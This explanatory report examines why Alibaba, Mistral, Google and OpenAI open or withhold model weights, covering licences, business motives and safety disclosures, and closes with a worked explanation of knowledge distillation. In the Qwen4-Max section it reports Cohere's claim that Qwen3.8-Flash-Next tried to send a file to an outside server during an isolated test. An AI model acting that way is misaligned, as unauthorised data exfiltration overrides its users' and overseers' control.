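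The gap between the open and closed models then widened. On 20 April Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which it said had the highest scores on six programming tests. The model it had published three days earlier had just 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* notes that the other open model of that generation had 27 billion. Qwen3.7-Max, also closed, followed on 20 May. *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, points out that the open models from Qwen3.6 onwards all fit on a single graphics processor. By contrast, a model Alibaba was giving away in February takes up 807 gigabytes.

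### Alibaba's cloud business

Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described small local models and large hosted ones as complementary. He thinks developers who try open Qwen models on their own machines will need cloud computing once they deploy a product.

Jordamøn reports that Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Its cloud business took in $4.15 billion in one quarter of 2025, or about $17 billion at a yearly rate, so it would have to grow roughly sixfold, or about 43% a year for five years. Alibaba had also pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. At its cloud conference in May, it presented Qwen3.7-Max together with a new server and upgraded cloud services, as one package for companies that want to build AI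 agents.

These reasons to sell computing don't all favour closed weights. Alibaba can also earn money from an open model when customers run it on Alibaba's cloud rather than a competitor's. It withheld the weights of its Max models until the summer of 2026 and then tried a licence that restricts hosting.

### Kimi K3 and the opening of Qwen3.8-Max

In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest and best-performing open-weight model yet. Moonshot first offered it through its own app and API, and gave a date for publishing the weights. On 19 July, days after K3 became available, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai. Alibaba sold access to the preview at about a tenth of the normal price and said open weights were coming "soon".

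The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba was partly trying to disrupt Moonshot's momentum. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June and was planning to go public in as little as six months. Until Moonshot published K3's weights, anyone who wanted to use the model had to become its customer. A cheap rival that also promised open weights could draw some of those people away.

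This is a journalist's interpretation, but the timing and the test results support it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Kimi K3 scored 60 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8-Max also cost more to use, at $1.13 per test task compared with $0.86 for K3, because it wrote many more tokens. If Alibaba had kept its model closed, it would have been asking customers to pay more for a model slightly weaker than one they could download. Alibaba promised the weights before these scores came out, but by then it could have tested K3 itself.

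K3 may well have prompted Alibaba to publish the model, though not to build it, since training at that scale takes months. Another likely reason is that Alibaba had lost its standing among developers of open models. While it kept its best models closed, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, took turns releasing the strongest open one. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* described opening a Max model as a change of business strategy.

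Alibaba began selling general access on 2 or 3 August, depending on the report, and Quartz (2026) wrote that the weights would follow the next week. Alibaba had not yet given an exact day, a licence or a model card, as noze complained, so companies that needed to keep data on their own machines couldn't plan around the promise. Alibaba did keep it, and the cloud company Vultr dates Qwen's release of the weights to 12 August. Two days later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60, so Alibaba had the second-best open model only briefly.

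The open version of Max doesn't accept images, unlike the hosted one. The omission looks more like a way to keep the paid version attractive than a safety measure. Qwen presents image input as one of the extra features of the official hosted version, and Alibaba left image and video input in the 27-billion-parameter model it published that month, which people can run on a laptop in compressed form. A safety reason is still conceivable, because a strong model might give more useful help to someone who can show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

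### Who needs Alibaba's permission?

Alibaba's own licence for the open Max model has two thresholds:

- **Showing the name:** a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.
- **Separate licence:** a company that sells access to AI models, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs Alibaba's permission if its total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

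eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) adds that companies can use the model internally without a separate licence, whatever their revenue.

Alibaba used stricter terms for a sibling model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its licence has no revenue floor, so even a tiny hosting company needs permission to use the model commercially. A host with $30 million in yearly revenue could sell access to the open Max model without permission but would need it for Flash-Next. A bank could run either model for its own staff.

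The Flash-Next licence also defines the businesses it restricts, which include hosting and AI work assistants. A company counts as hosting the model if it gives customers real control over what goes into the model, how it runs or what it is trained on, but not if it merely passes requests to another company's servers. The licence's examples of AI work assistants are Qoder and QwenWork, both Alibaba products. Translation tools and shopping assistants are exempt. The restricted businesses are thus the ones in which Alibaba itself wants to make money. The licence doesn't list dangerous uses and requires only that users obey the law and respect intellectual property.

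Forkast also interprets the Max licence as an attempt to control or charge anyone who builds a competing hosting business on Alibaba's work. It reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong around the release. Investors may have liked the terms, but the rise could have had other causes.

eWeek goes further and argues that the small model works as bait. Developers start with the free 27-billion-parameter model, grow, move up to Max and "inevitably" reach the $50 million limit. Most of them won't. The limit applies to two kinds of business, and a successful airline or game studio that builds on Max may never owe Alibaba anything. The argument does hold for companies that want to compete with Alibaba's cloud or its coding tools.

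### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company said it would soon publish smaller models from the same series. In December it published one with 35 billion parameters, returning to its spring arrangement of keeping the largest model closed and opening smaller ones.

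Safety had become more prominent in the meantime. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the new model's ability to attack computer systems, but kept data on finding and repairing flaws. It also trained the model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report, *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, describes similar steps by competitors: Moonshot deliberately weakened the attack skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent limited the cybersecurity training of its new model to defence.

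These measures don't show that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max because it feared misuse, since they change the weights themselves and so would also make the model safer to publish. Alibaba also said its internal evaluations had found no evidence that the model would substantially improve users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If that is right, the main safety reason for withholding it is weaker. Closing the weights doesn't address Cohere's complaint either, since everyone who uses a model through an API sends their data to the provider.

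Safety concerns also explain the order of events poorly. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max in August. Its model card lists results on 31 tests of coding, office work, knowledge and similar abilities, but none of them measures whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or how reliably it refuses to. Three months later, Alibaba announced more safety work for a new Max model than it had for any earlier one described here, but kept the new model closed.

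No known public assessment of dangerous capabilities would justify opening Qwen3.8-Max or closing Qwen4-Max. Alibaba has shared only the conclusion of its internal evaluations of Qwen4-Max, and TecAdmin reported that the company had published no technical report or model card for it by late November. Such limited disclosure is common among Chinese developers. In an October survey of 857 models from leading Chinese companies, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for about 31 (3.6%).

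Competition doesn't fully explain the November decision, because Moonshot had a strong new model out then too. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by only 0.2 points on one programming test and lost to it by almost 19 on another. Qwen4-Max may be a better product to sell. It uses 25% fewer active parameters than Qwen3.8-Max, and Alibaba charges 25% less for it, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The August model was expensive to use and had a better free rival, so Alibaba gave up less by publishing it.

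The simplest account is that Alibaba normally withholds its best model to support its cloud business, and made an exception when Moonshot threatened to draw developers' attention away. That account isn't settled, because Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max for several reasons at once. If it publishes Qwen4-Max's weights when the next Max model arrives, a commercial delay will look more likely than a lasting worry about misuse.

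### Mistral's changing licences

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open for research; commercial use needs a paid licence |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed, but customers can host it |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open under Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open under a modified MIT licence |
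| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Sold from 6 October; open at the end of the month, with limits on hosting |

Mistral became known for its open models but began selling closed ones early on. It launched its flagship, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024. A summary of the launch, *Mistral Large*, describes the model as closed and second only to GPT-4 among models sold through an API. On the same day, according to Mistral's *Changelog* (2026), the company added "open" to the names of two older models on its API so customers could see which ones they could also download.

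Mistral compromised with Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. Anyone could download and study the weights, but businesses had to buy a licence. For researchers this is nearly as good as full openness, and it lets them examine the company's largest model. The licence, like others, does little to prevent misuse. Mistral had evidently decided that it could release the weights and still charge companies to use the model.

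Mistral has also withheld small models. In October 2024 it kept the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3B closed, three months after releasing the weights of a model about 40 times larger. Nobody would expect the smaller model to be more dangerous. A model that small can run on a phone, and Mistral may have hoped to sell it to device makers.

Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, shows the commercial motive most clearly. The model was closed, but Willison noted in *Medium is the new large* that customers could run it on their own machines with as few as four graphics processors. On the same day, Mistral launched a product for large companies, which they could also host themselves. Many companies prefer open models because they can keep their data in-house. Mistral was selling this privacy, which companies could have had for free if it had published the weights. Letting customers host the model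 also gives up much of the safety benefit of an API, though Mistral still knew who its customers were.

Willison (2025) found a hint at the bottom of the Medium 3 announcement that Mistral would open something "large" and was working on it "over the next few weeks". The next Large model came out almost seven months later, on 2 December. This time Mistral published both the finished version and the base model under Apache 2.0, which lets companies use and host the model commercially. The base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it suits people who want to adapt it heavily, and it has had little or no training to refuse requests.

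Mistral gave away its new flagship, Large 3, after charging for a medium-sized model in the spring. It claimed only that Large 3 matched the best open models on general requests. If so, it had little revenue to lose by publishing the model, which may explain the decision. In April 2026 Mistral also opened Medium 3.5, which it called "frontier-class", reversing its policy for the medium size as well.

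### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched Large 4 on its API on 6 October 2026, at half price for two weeks. It called the model open-weight, said the weights were "coming soon", and published them at the end of the month. Alibaba had done much the same in August, so each company was briefly the only seller of a model whose weights it had already promised to release.

OpenAI studied how people used each size of GPT-2 before deciding whether to release the next, but Alibaba and Mistral committed to releasing the weights before most users had tried the model. A few weeks of API access might still expose a serious fault in time for the developer to fix it, but such a short delay mainly brings in early customers while interest is highest.

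The terms for Large 4 restrict other companies from hosting it, which they could do freely with Large 3. Since September 2026, Mistral has itself sold access through its API to GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October it added a smaller version at $0.15 per million input tokens. The hosting restriction lets Mistral stop its competitors from doing the same with Large 4, or make them pay.

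Mistral also withheld a variant of Large 4 for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Only selected partners can use it. Of the two companies' decisions to withhold a model, this one is the most likely to have been made for safety, because the same skills would help a criminal and Mistral gave up sales to everyone else. Mistral published the large general model and withheld a particular ability, which matches the danger more closely than withholding models by size. How much the restriction protects anyone depends on how hard it is to train the same skills into the open version.

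It's less clear whether Mistral tested its large models for dangerous capabilities before it opened them. Its changelog gives dates, prices and some licences, but no reasons. Mistral's legal site offers documentation to download and classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", but that classification is a legal category, not a test result. Arguing that Mistral found Large 4 safe to publish would require results from tests on a version with its refusals removed.

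## Why does Google publish Gemma but not Gemini?

Google gives its open and closed models different names. Anyone can download Gemma, while Gemini stays on Google's servers or inside its products. Google says it sizes Gemma for machines that people own, and it earns money from Gemini. In its launch post and technical report for Gemma 4, the current generation, it gives no safety reason for stopping at 31 billion parameters.

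### Two brands from the same research

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma*, describes the series as lightweight open models that use the same technology as Gemini. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 splits text into tokens the same way Gemini does, and Google trained the larger versions with a method from Gemini that keeps a training run going when some chips fail. Google has also trained Gemma models by distillation from larger models.

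The two families may share much of their training data too. The Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *Gemma 4*, finds that Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training data differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. This is weak evidence because the lab also marked the summary down for being too general.

The largest first-generation Gemma model had 7 billion parameters, and the largest in each generation since has had about 30 billion. Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)* lists the release dates.

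| Released | Largest Gemma | Licence | Gemini flagship at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma 1, 7 billion | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Google's own terms | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026. It added a fifth in June, a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*), so the largest size did not change. Gemma 4 was still the newest generation on 3 December, when Google released MedGemma 2, a medical model built on it (PC-Tablet, *Google Releases MedGemma 2 for Clinical Tools and Offline Care*). Google had by then updated its closed line, making Gemini 4 Argon, which it calls its most capable model, generally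 available on 13 October.

Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that earlier versions came with Google's own, more restrictive licence, which included a list of prohibited uses that Apache 2.0 does not have. Google says it made the change because developers asked for it. A list of prohibited uses does little to stop misuse, so removing it probably has little effect on safety, but the change does suggest that Google was not relying on the licence to control what people do with Gemma.

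### What Google says Gemma is for

Google says in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that it sized the models to run and be fine-tuned on particular hardware, from Android phones to laptops and workstations. The two smallest work offline on a phone, and the two largest fit on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

This target largely explains the ceiling. At two bytes per parameter, 80 gigabytes can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the text the model is processing also takes up memory. Gemma 4 31B needs about 64 gigabytes. Google also publishes a compressed version that needs about 19 and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

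Small models have uses that a closed flagship cannot serve. According to Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2*, a hospital can run MedGemma 2 where it keeps its patient records, and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences is adapting MedGemma to build and test tools for sorting outpatients by urgency. CellGemma, which predicts how human cells respond to drugs, runs on a single workstation graphics card, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Introduces CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses* (2026). Its users are scientists who want to screen thousands of compounds without renting a cluster.

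Google also benefits. The launch post describes Gemma as a complement to Gemini and sends developers who outgrow their own machines to Google Cloud, which "removes all compute ceilings". On Android the path from the open model to the closed one is even more direct, since developers can build a prototype with Gemma 4 that will later work with Gemini Nano 4, Google's closed model for phones. (Nano also shows that the two brands don't divide neatly by size. Google keeps some small models closed as well.)

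Unlike Meta in the Llama years, Google has a cloud business and a phone operating system through which it can recover the cost of free models. Google counted 400 million Gemma downloads at the April launch, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported a billion on 20 August. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly.

### Is the ceiling a safety limit?

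Google comes closest to giving a safety reason in the technical report, where it makes a general promise to share models only when it is "confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It does not link this promise to a parameter count.

Gemma's history also makes it unlikely that Google limits the models' size for safety. If Google had chosen about 30 billion parameters to keep dangerous abilities out of open models, it should have reconsidered that number as small models improved. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3. Gemma 4's smallest version, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, scored 43.4, about the same as the largest model from the year before. Some of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, but anyone who downloads the model gets that mode too.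 Google kept the size nearly constant while capability rose, as one would expect if it chose the size to suit particular hardware.

The ceiling may still reduce risk without Google intending it, if it keeps Gemma well behind the strongest models. How far behind Gemma is depends on the test. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 on Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, while the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Under the site's rating formula, a 57-point gap means that people would prefer the leader's answer only about 58% of the time. But Arena mostly measures how much people like an answer in conversation. The gap could be far larger in long, difficult work, including the kinds that matter most for weapons or cyberattacks.

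Larger open models had also overtaken Gemma. Google ranked the 31-billion-parameter model third among open models at launch, but it was eighth in the technical report's table for June, and every model above it had at least 744 billion parameters. Gemma 4 therefore probably added little to what was already available to an attacker with a rack of servers, though it may have added more for someone with one graphics card.

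### The 124-billion-parameter Gemma

Google may have a larger Gemma that it has not released. Around the April launch, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, apparently mentioned a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters in a post on X. The Reddit user cgs019283 wrote in *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well* that Dean had then deleted the mention. Other people discussing the launch online mentioned the same number, so Dean probably did post it.

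This is the only evidence, and it is weak. It doesn't establish that Google finished the model or ever meant to publish it. Dean may have made a mistake, although none of the published sizes is close to 124 billion parameters.

The Reddit user wondered whether the model had beaten Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheap closed models. No test results support this guess. It makes commercial sense, because a free model most undercuts the paid models just above it, which for Gemma are the cheapest versions of Gemini. But the model could equally have been disappointing or late.

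Hardware alone would not have ruled out publishing a 124-billion-parameter model. Google's compressed version of the 31-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.62 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the larger model would need about 77 gigabytes and would barely fit on an 80-gigabyte processor. The goal of running on a single processor is therefore a good reason not to publish a trillion-parameter model, but a weaker reason to stop at 31 billion.

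### How Google assesses Gemma before release

Google's Gemma team writes in the technical report that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The results that follow cover whether the models produce content that Google's policies forbid: sexual abuse of children, other sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment, and dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm. Google reports few violations at any model size and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no figures.

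Google ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open model. Google does not describe any test in which someone first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing. Meta's framework commits the company to retraining a model in the dangerous subject before publishing the weights.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses dangerous AI capabilities. Version 3.1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes control. The Gemma 4 technical report mentions the framework once, in a sentence about how Google tries to "balance development speed with targeted safety testing" while keeping its commitments. The report gives no results for any of these areas.

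Google has published more than this for Gemini. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google listed the main findings in each area of the framework and said whether the model had reached a critical capability level, the point at which Google calls for stronger safeguards. It had also published more for Gemma. In the Gemma 3 report, Google said it had tested the models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged that knowledge to be low. That finding doesn't necessarily apply to a successor that scores twice as high on graduate-level science.

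Google may well have run such tests on Gemma 4 and found nothing alarming. A 31-billion-parameter model that trails several open rivals is not an obvious danger. But outsiders cannot verify the claim of equal treatment, and equal treatment would not be enough. The framework protects against misuse with security measures that prevent theft of the weights and safeguards on the deployed model. Publishing the weights gives up the first protection entirely and much of the second. An open model therefore needs a stricter test than a closed one with the same abilities.

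Two of Google's other assurances are easy to overestimate. In the launch post, Google says Gemma goes through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its closed models. These protocols can assure a customer that nobody tampered with the files, but they don't affect what the model can help someone do. In the technical report, Google also commits to monitoring how people use its models. It cannot monitor a copy that runs offline on somebody's laptop, a use it advertises.

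### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI made a similar split in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without publishing the weights. OpenAI presented the open models as a complement to the models it sells and directed customers who wanted image input or built-in tools to its API.

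OpenAI's larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest Gemma. OpenAI stores most of them at roughly four bits each so that the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Google aimed at the same machine but chose a very different size. The bigger model was less popular. A chart in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives it an Arena rating of 1354, against 1451 for Gemma 4 31B, which is eight months newer.

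OpenAI made a fuller case for the safety of this release than Google did for Gemma 4. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the launch in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and published the results. It had more to explain because it had kept its language models closed for six years, while Google was releasing the fourth generation of a familiar series.

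In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI built them on its August models, in the same two sizes, so they did not bring its open models any closer to its flagship.

### Why the name matters

Google and OpenAI have never led people to expect their flagships' weights, so people treat each new closed flagship as normal, and neither company has to give a reason that others could check. Nobody asked Google why it had not published Gemini 4 Argon. By contrast, reporters and investors wanted to know why Meta had failed to release Behemoth, because Meta had announced it as a member of the Llama 4 family. When Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, people compared it with the open Max model from August.

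One could object that Google isn't withholding anything, any more than Anthropic is, and that it's unfair to criticize Google for releasing Gemma when it could have published nothing. This is reasonable as a complaint about fairness. Customers also gain from the clear division between Gemma and Gemini, because a company that builds on Gemma knows it will get a small model under a stable licence.

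The brand is irrelevant to judging risk, though. Judging whether withholding Gemini's weights makes anyone safer requires comparing what Gemini can do with what Gemma can do once its refusals are removed.

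## How is a small open model trained from a large withheld one?

A developer that withholds a large model can still use it to improve the smaller models it publishes, as Meta did with Behemoth and Muse Spark. The usual method is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). In the fullest version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which are available only to someone running the teacher.

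### What a single right answer leaves out

A language model reads some text and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

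In ordinary training, the model learns to give a higher probability to the hard label, the token that came next in a real text. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, instead of the hard label or alongside it.

Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a", the next word is "cup", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student's probability, T = 1 |
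|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 2 | 0.665 |
| mug | 1 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.090 |
| bowl | 0 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 1 | 0.245 |

The student ranks "bowl" above "mug", the reverse of the teacher's order. The hard label doesn't reveal this, because the student already gives "cup" the same probability as the teacher. Training on the hard label would raise "cup" and lower both of the other words, including "mug", which is already too low. Training on the soft targets leaves "cup" where it is, raises "mug" and lowers "bowl".

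Ordinary training would probably correct the mistake eventually, since other sentences in the data have people drinking tea from mugs. But each sentence supplies only one next word, so this takes many examples. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that soft targets carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from less data. Their example is an image classifier shown a BMW, which may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than "carrot". The ratio shows something about how the classifier generalises.

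### The distillation loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. A common form for distillation combines both kinds of target:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(hard label) + λ · T² · KL(teacher‖student)

- **CE(hard label)** is the cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct token at temperature 1. In the example it is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41.
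- **KL(teacher‖student)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, both at temperature T. For each token, multiply the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then add up the results. The total is zero only if the two lists match.
- **λ** is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the student learns only from the real text, and at 1 only from the teacher.
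- **T²** keeps the two parts in balance when the developer changes the temperature.

At temperature 2, the student in the example gives "cup" 0.506, "mug" 0.186 and "bowl" 0.307. The first term of the divergence is zero because both models give "cup" the same probability. The other two terms add up to 0.307 × ln(0.307/0.186) + 0.186 × ln(0.186/0.307), or about 0.060. Multiplying by T² = 4 gives 0.24. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.24, or about 0.32.

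A higher temperature helps when the teacher is so confident that the other tokens get almost no probability and hardly affect the loss. But it also weakens the corrections from the soft targets by roughly a factor of T², which the T² in the formula offsets.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network's ordinary training used none of the usual techniques to prevent memorising the data.

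The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they adjusted one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from pictures of other digits that the teacher gave a small probability of being a 3. Hard labels could not have taught it this, because none of the remaining labels was a 3.

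### Twelve exabytes of probabilities

Real vocabularies are much bigger than three words. With 200,000 tokens and two bytes for each value, the teacher's full output for one position in a text takes up 400 kilobytes. Storing the outputs for 30 trillion tokens, about the number Meta reported for Behemoth, would take 12 exabytes, or 12 million terabytes. The text itself fits in about 120 terabytes at four bytes per token.

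To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes. If they keep 256 per position, with two bytes for each token's value and four to identify the token, they need about 1.5 kilobytes per position, or 46 petabytes for 30 trillion tokens. That is a lot of storage, but a large technology company can afford it.

Cutting the list distorts the probabilities the student learns. If a developer kept only the top two words in the example and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the student would learn a probability of 0.731 for "cup", 0.269 for "mug" and zero for "bowl". Because the rarest tokens are dropped every time, the student learns to give the common ones too much probability. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites one earlier paper that found that a few tokens hold most of the teacher's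 probability, and two others that found that keeping too few tokens makes the student worse than one trained on the full list.

A developer can instead run the teacher and student together and store nothing, but it then has to keep the teacher in memory and run its forward passes during training. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token, while training takes about six. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and Maverick has 17 billion, so running Behemoth over all of Maverick's training text would have taken more than five times as much computing as training Maverick itself (2 × 288 / (6 × 17) ≈ 5.6).

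### Llama 4 Maverick: learning while the teacher trains

Meta avoided most of that computation through codistillation, which here means that the student learns from outputs the teacher produces during its own training. Behemoth had to make a forward pass over its training text anyway, so producing the probabilities for that text took almost no extra computation. According to Meta's launch post, quoted in Capacity Media's *Meet Meta’s Llama 4*, these probabilities covered most of the data used to train the student. Meta ran Behemoth separately over any new data.

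The additional passes through Behemoth could still take a lot of computing. If a tenth (an invented figure) of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens had been new to Behemoth, those passes would have taken more than half as much computing as training Maverick.

The loss combined Behemoth's probabilities (the soft targets) with the real next tokens (the hard targets). Meta changed the weight between them, λ, during training, but the description doesn't give the schedule. One reason to vary λ is that a half-trained teacher gives worse probabilities than a finished one. If Maverick learned from outputs that Behemoth produced early in its run, it may have needed to rely more on the real text for those examples.

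The improvement Meta claimed for Maverick is hard to judge because the company published no figures for a version trained without Behemoth. Meta also presented Behemoth as a teacher for Scout, though it described codistillation only for Maverick.

### Gemma: sampling the teacher's probabilities

Google has published a clearer measurement. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the second generation of Google's open models, gives a loss with no hard label and no temperature:

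L = −Σ P_T(x) · log P_S(x)

P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token x after the same text. The formula is the cross-entropy between the two, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Training the student cannot change that term, so the formula has the same effect as the general loss with λ = 1 and T = 1.

Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models this way, the first on 512 of its own TPU chips and the second on 4,096. It trained the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, on ordinary text prediction. To measure the gain, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once normally and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 67.7. That is a large improvement from a teacher only about three and a half times the student's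 size, but the run was short, using a quarter as many tokens as Google used for the released 2-billion-parameter model.

For Gemma 3, Google changed how it selected the teacher's probabilities. At each position it drew 256 tokens at random, favoring likelier ones, then set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. In the tea example, "bowl" would come up in about 9% of draws, but a rule that kept only the top two words would never include it. Over trillions of positions, the student is therefore also trained on some rare tokens.

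The Gemma 3 report also compared a large teacher with a small one. The small teacher gave better results in short training runs and the large one in long runs. So a developer needs to train the student for a long time to benefit from a very large teacher.

### Qwen3: correcting the student's own answers

Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models after they had learned to predict text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the procedure strong-to-weak distillation. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B were the teachers for five dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

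In the first phase, the teachers answered prompts, sometimes after reasoning at length and sometimes directly, and the students trained on the answers. This is called off-policy distillation because the student learns from text that another model wrote. Its weakness appears in use, when the student has to continue from its own text. An early error in a mathematical proof soon puts it in a situation that never came up in the teacher's better proofs.

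The second phase, on-policy distillation, deals with this. It repeats four steps:

1. Alibaba samples a prompt.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The teacher reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The student thus gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. Developers often measure the distance in the other direction here, as KL(student‖teacher). This mainly penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, whereas the direction used earlier mainly penalises it for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher finds likely.

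*Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a version that needs only the probability each model gives, at each position, to the token the student wrote. In the tea example, if the student writes "bowl", the penalty is ln(0.245/0.090), or 1. If it writes "mug", the penalty is −1, which encourages it to write "mug" more often. The penalty for "cup" is zero. Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average penalty is 0.245 − 0.090 = 0.155, which is the full reverse divergence at temperature 1. A developer can therefore estimate the divergence without computing it over the whole vocabulary.

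This stage can use a modest amount of data. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) reports an experiment with two open Qwen3 models. The student first trained on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions with λ = 0.5. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 prompts and trained on those with λ = 1.

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student after the first phase.

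| Training after the first phase | Score on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

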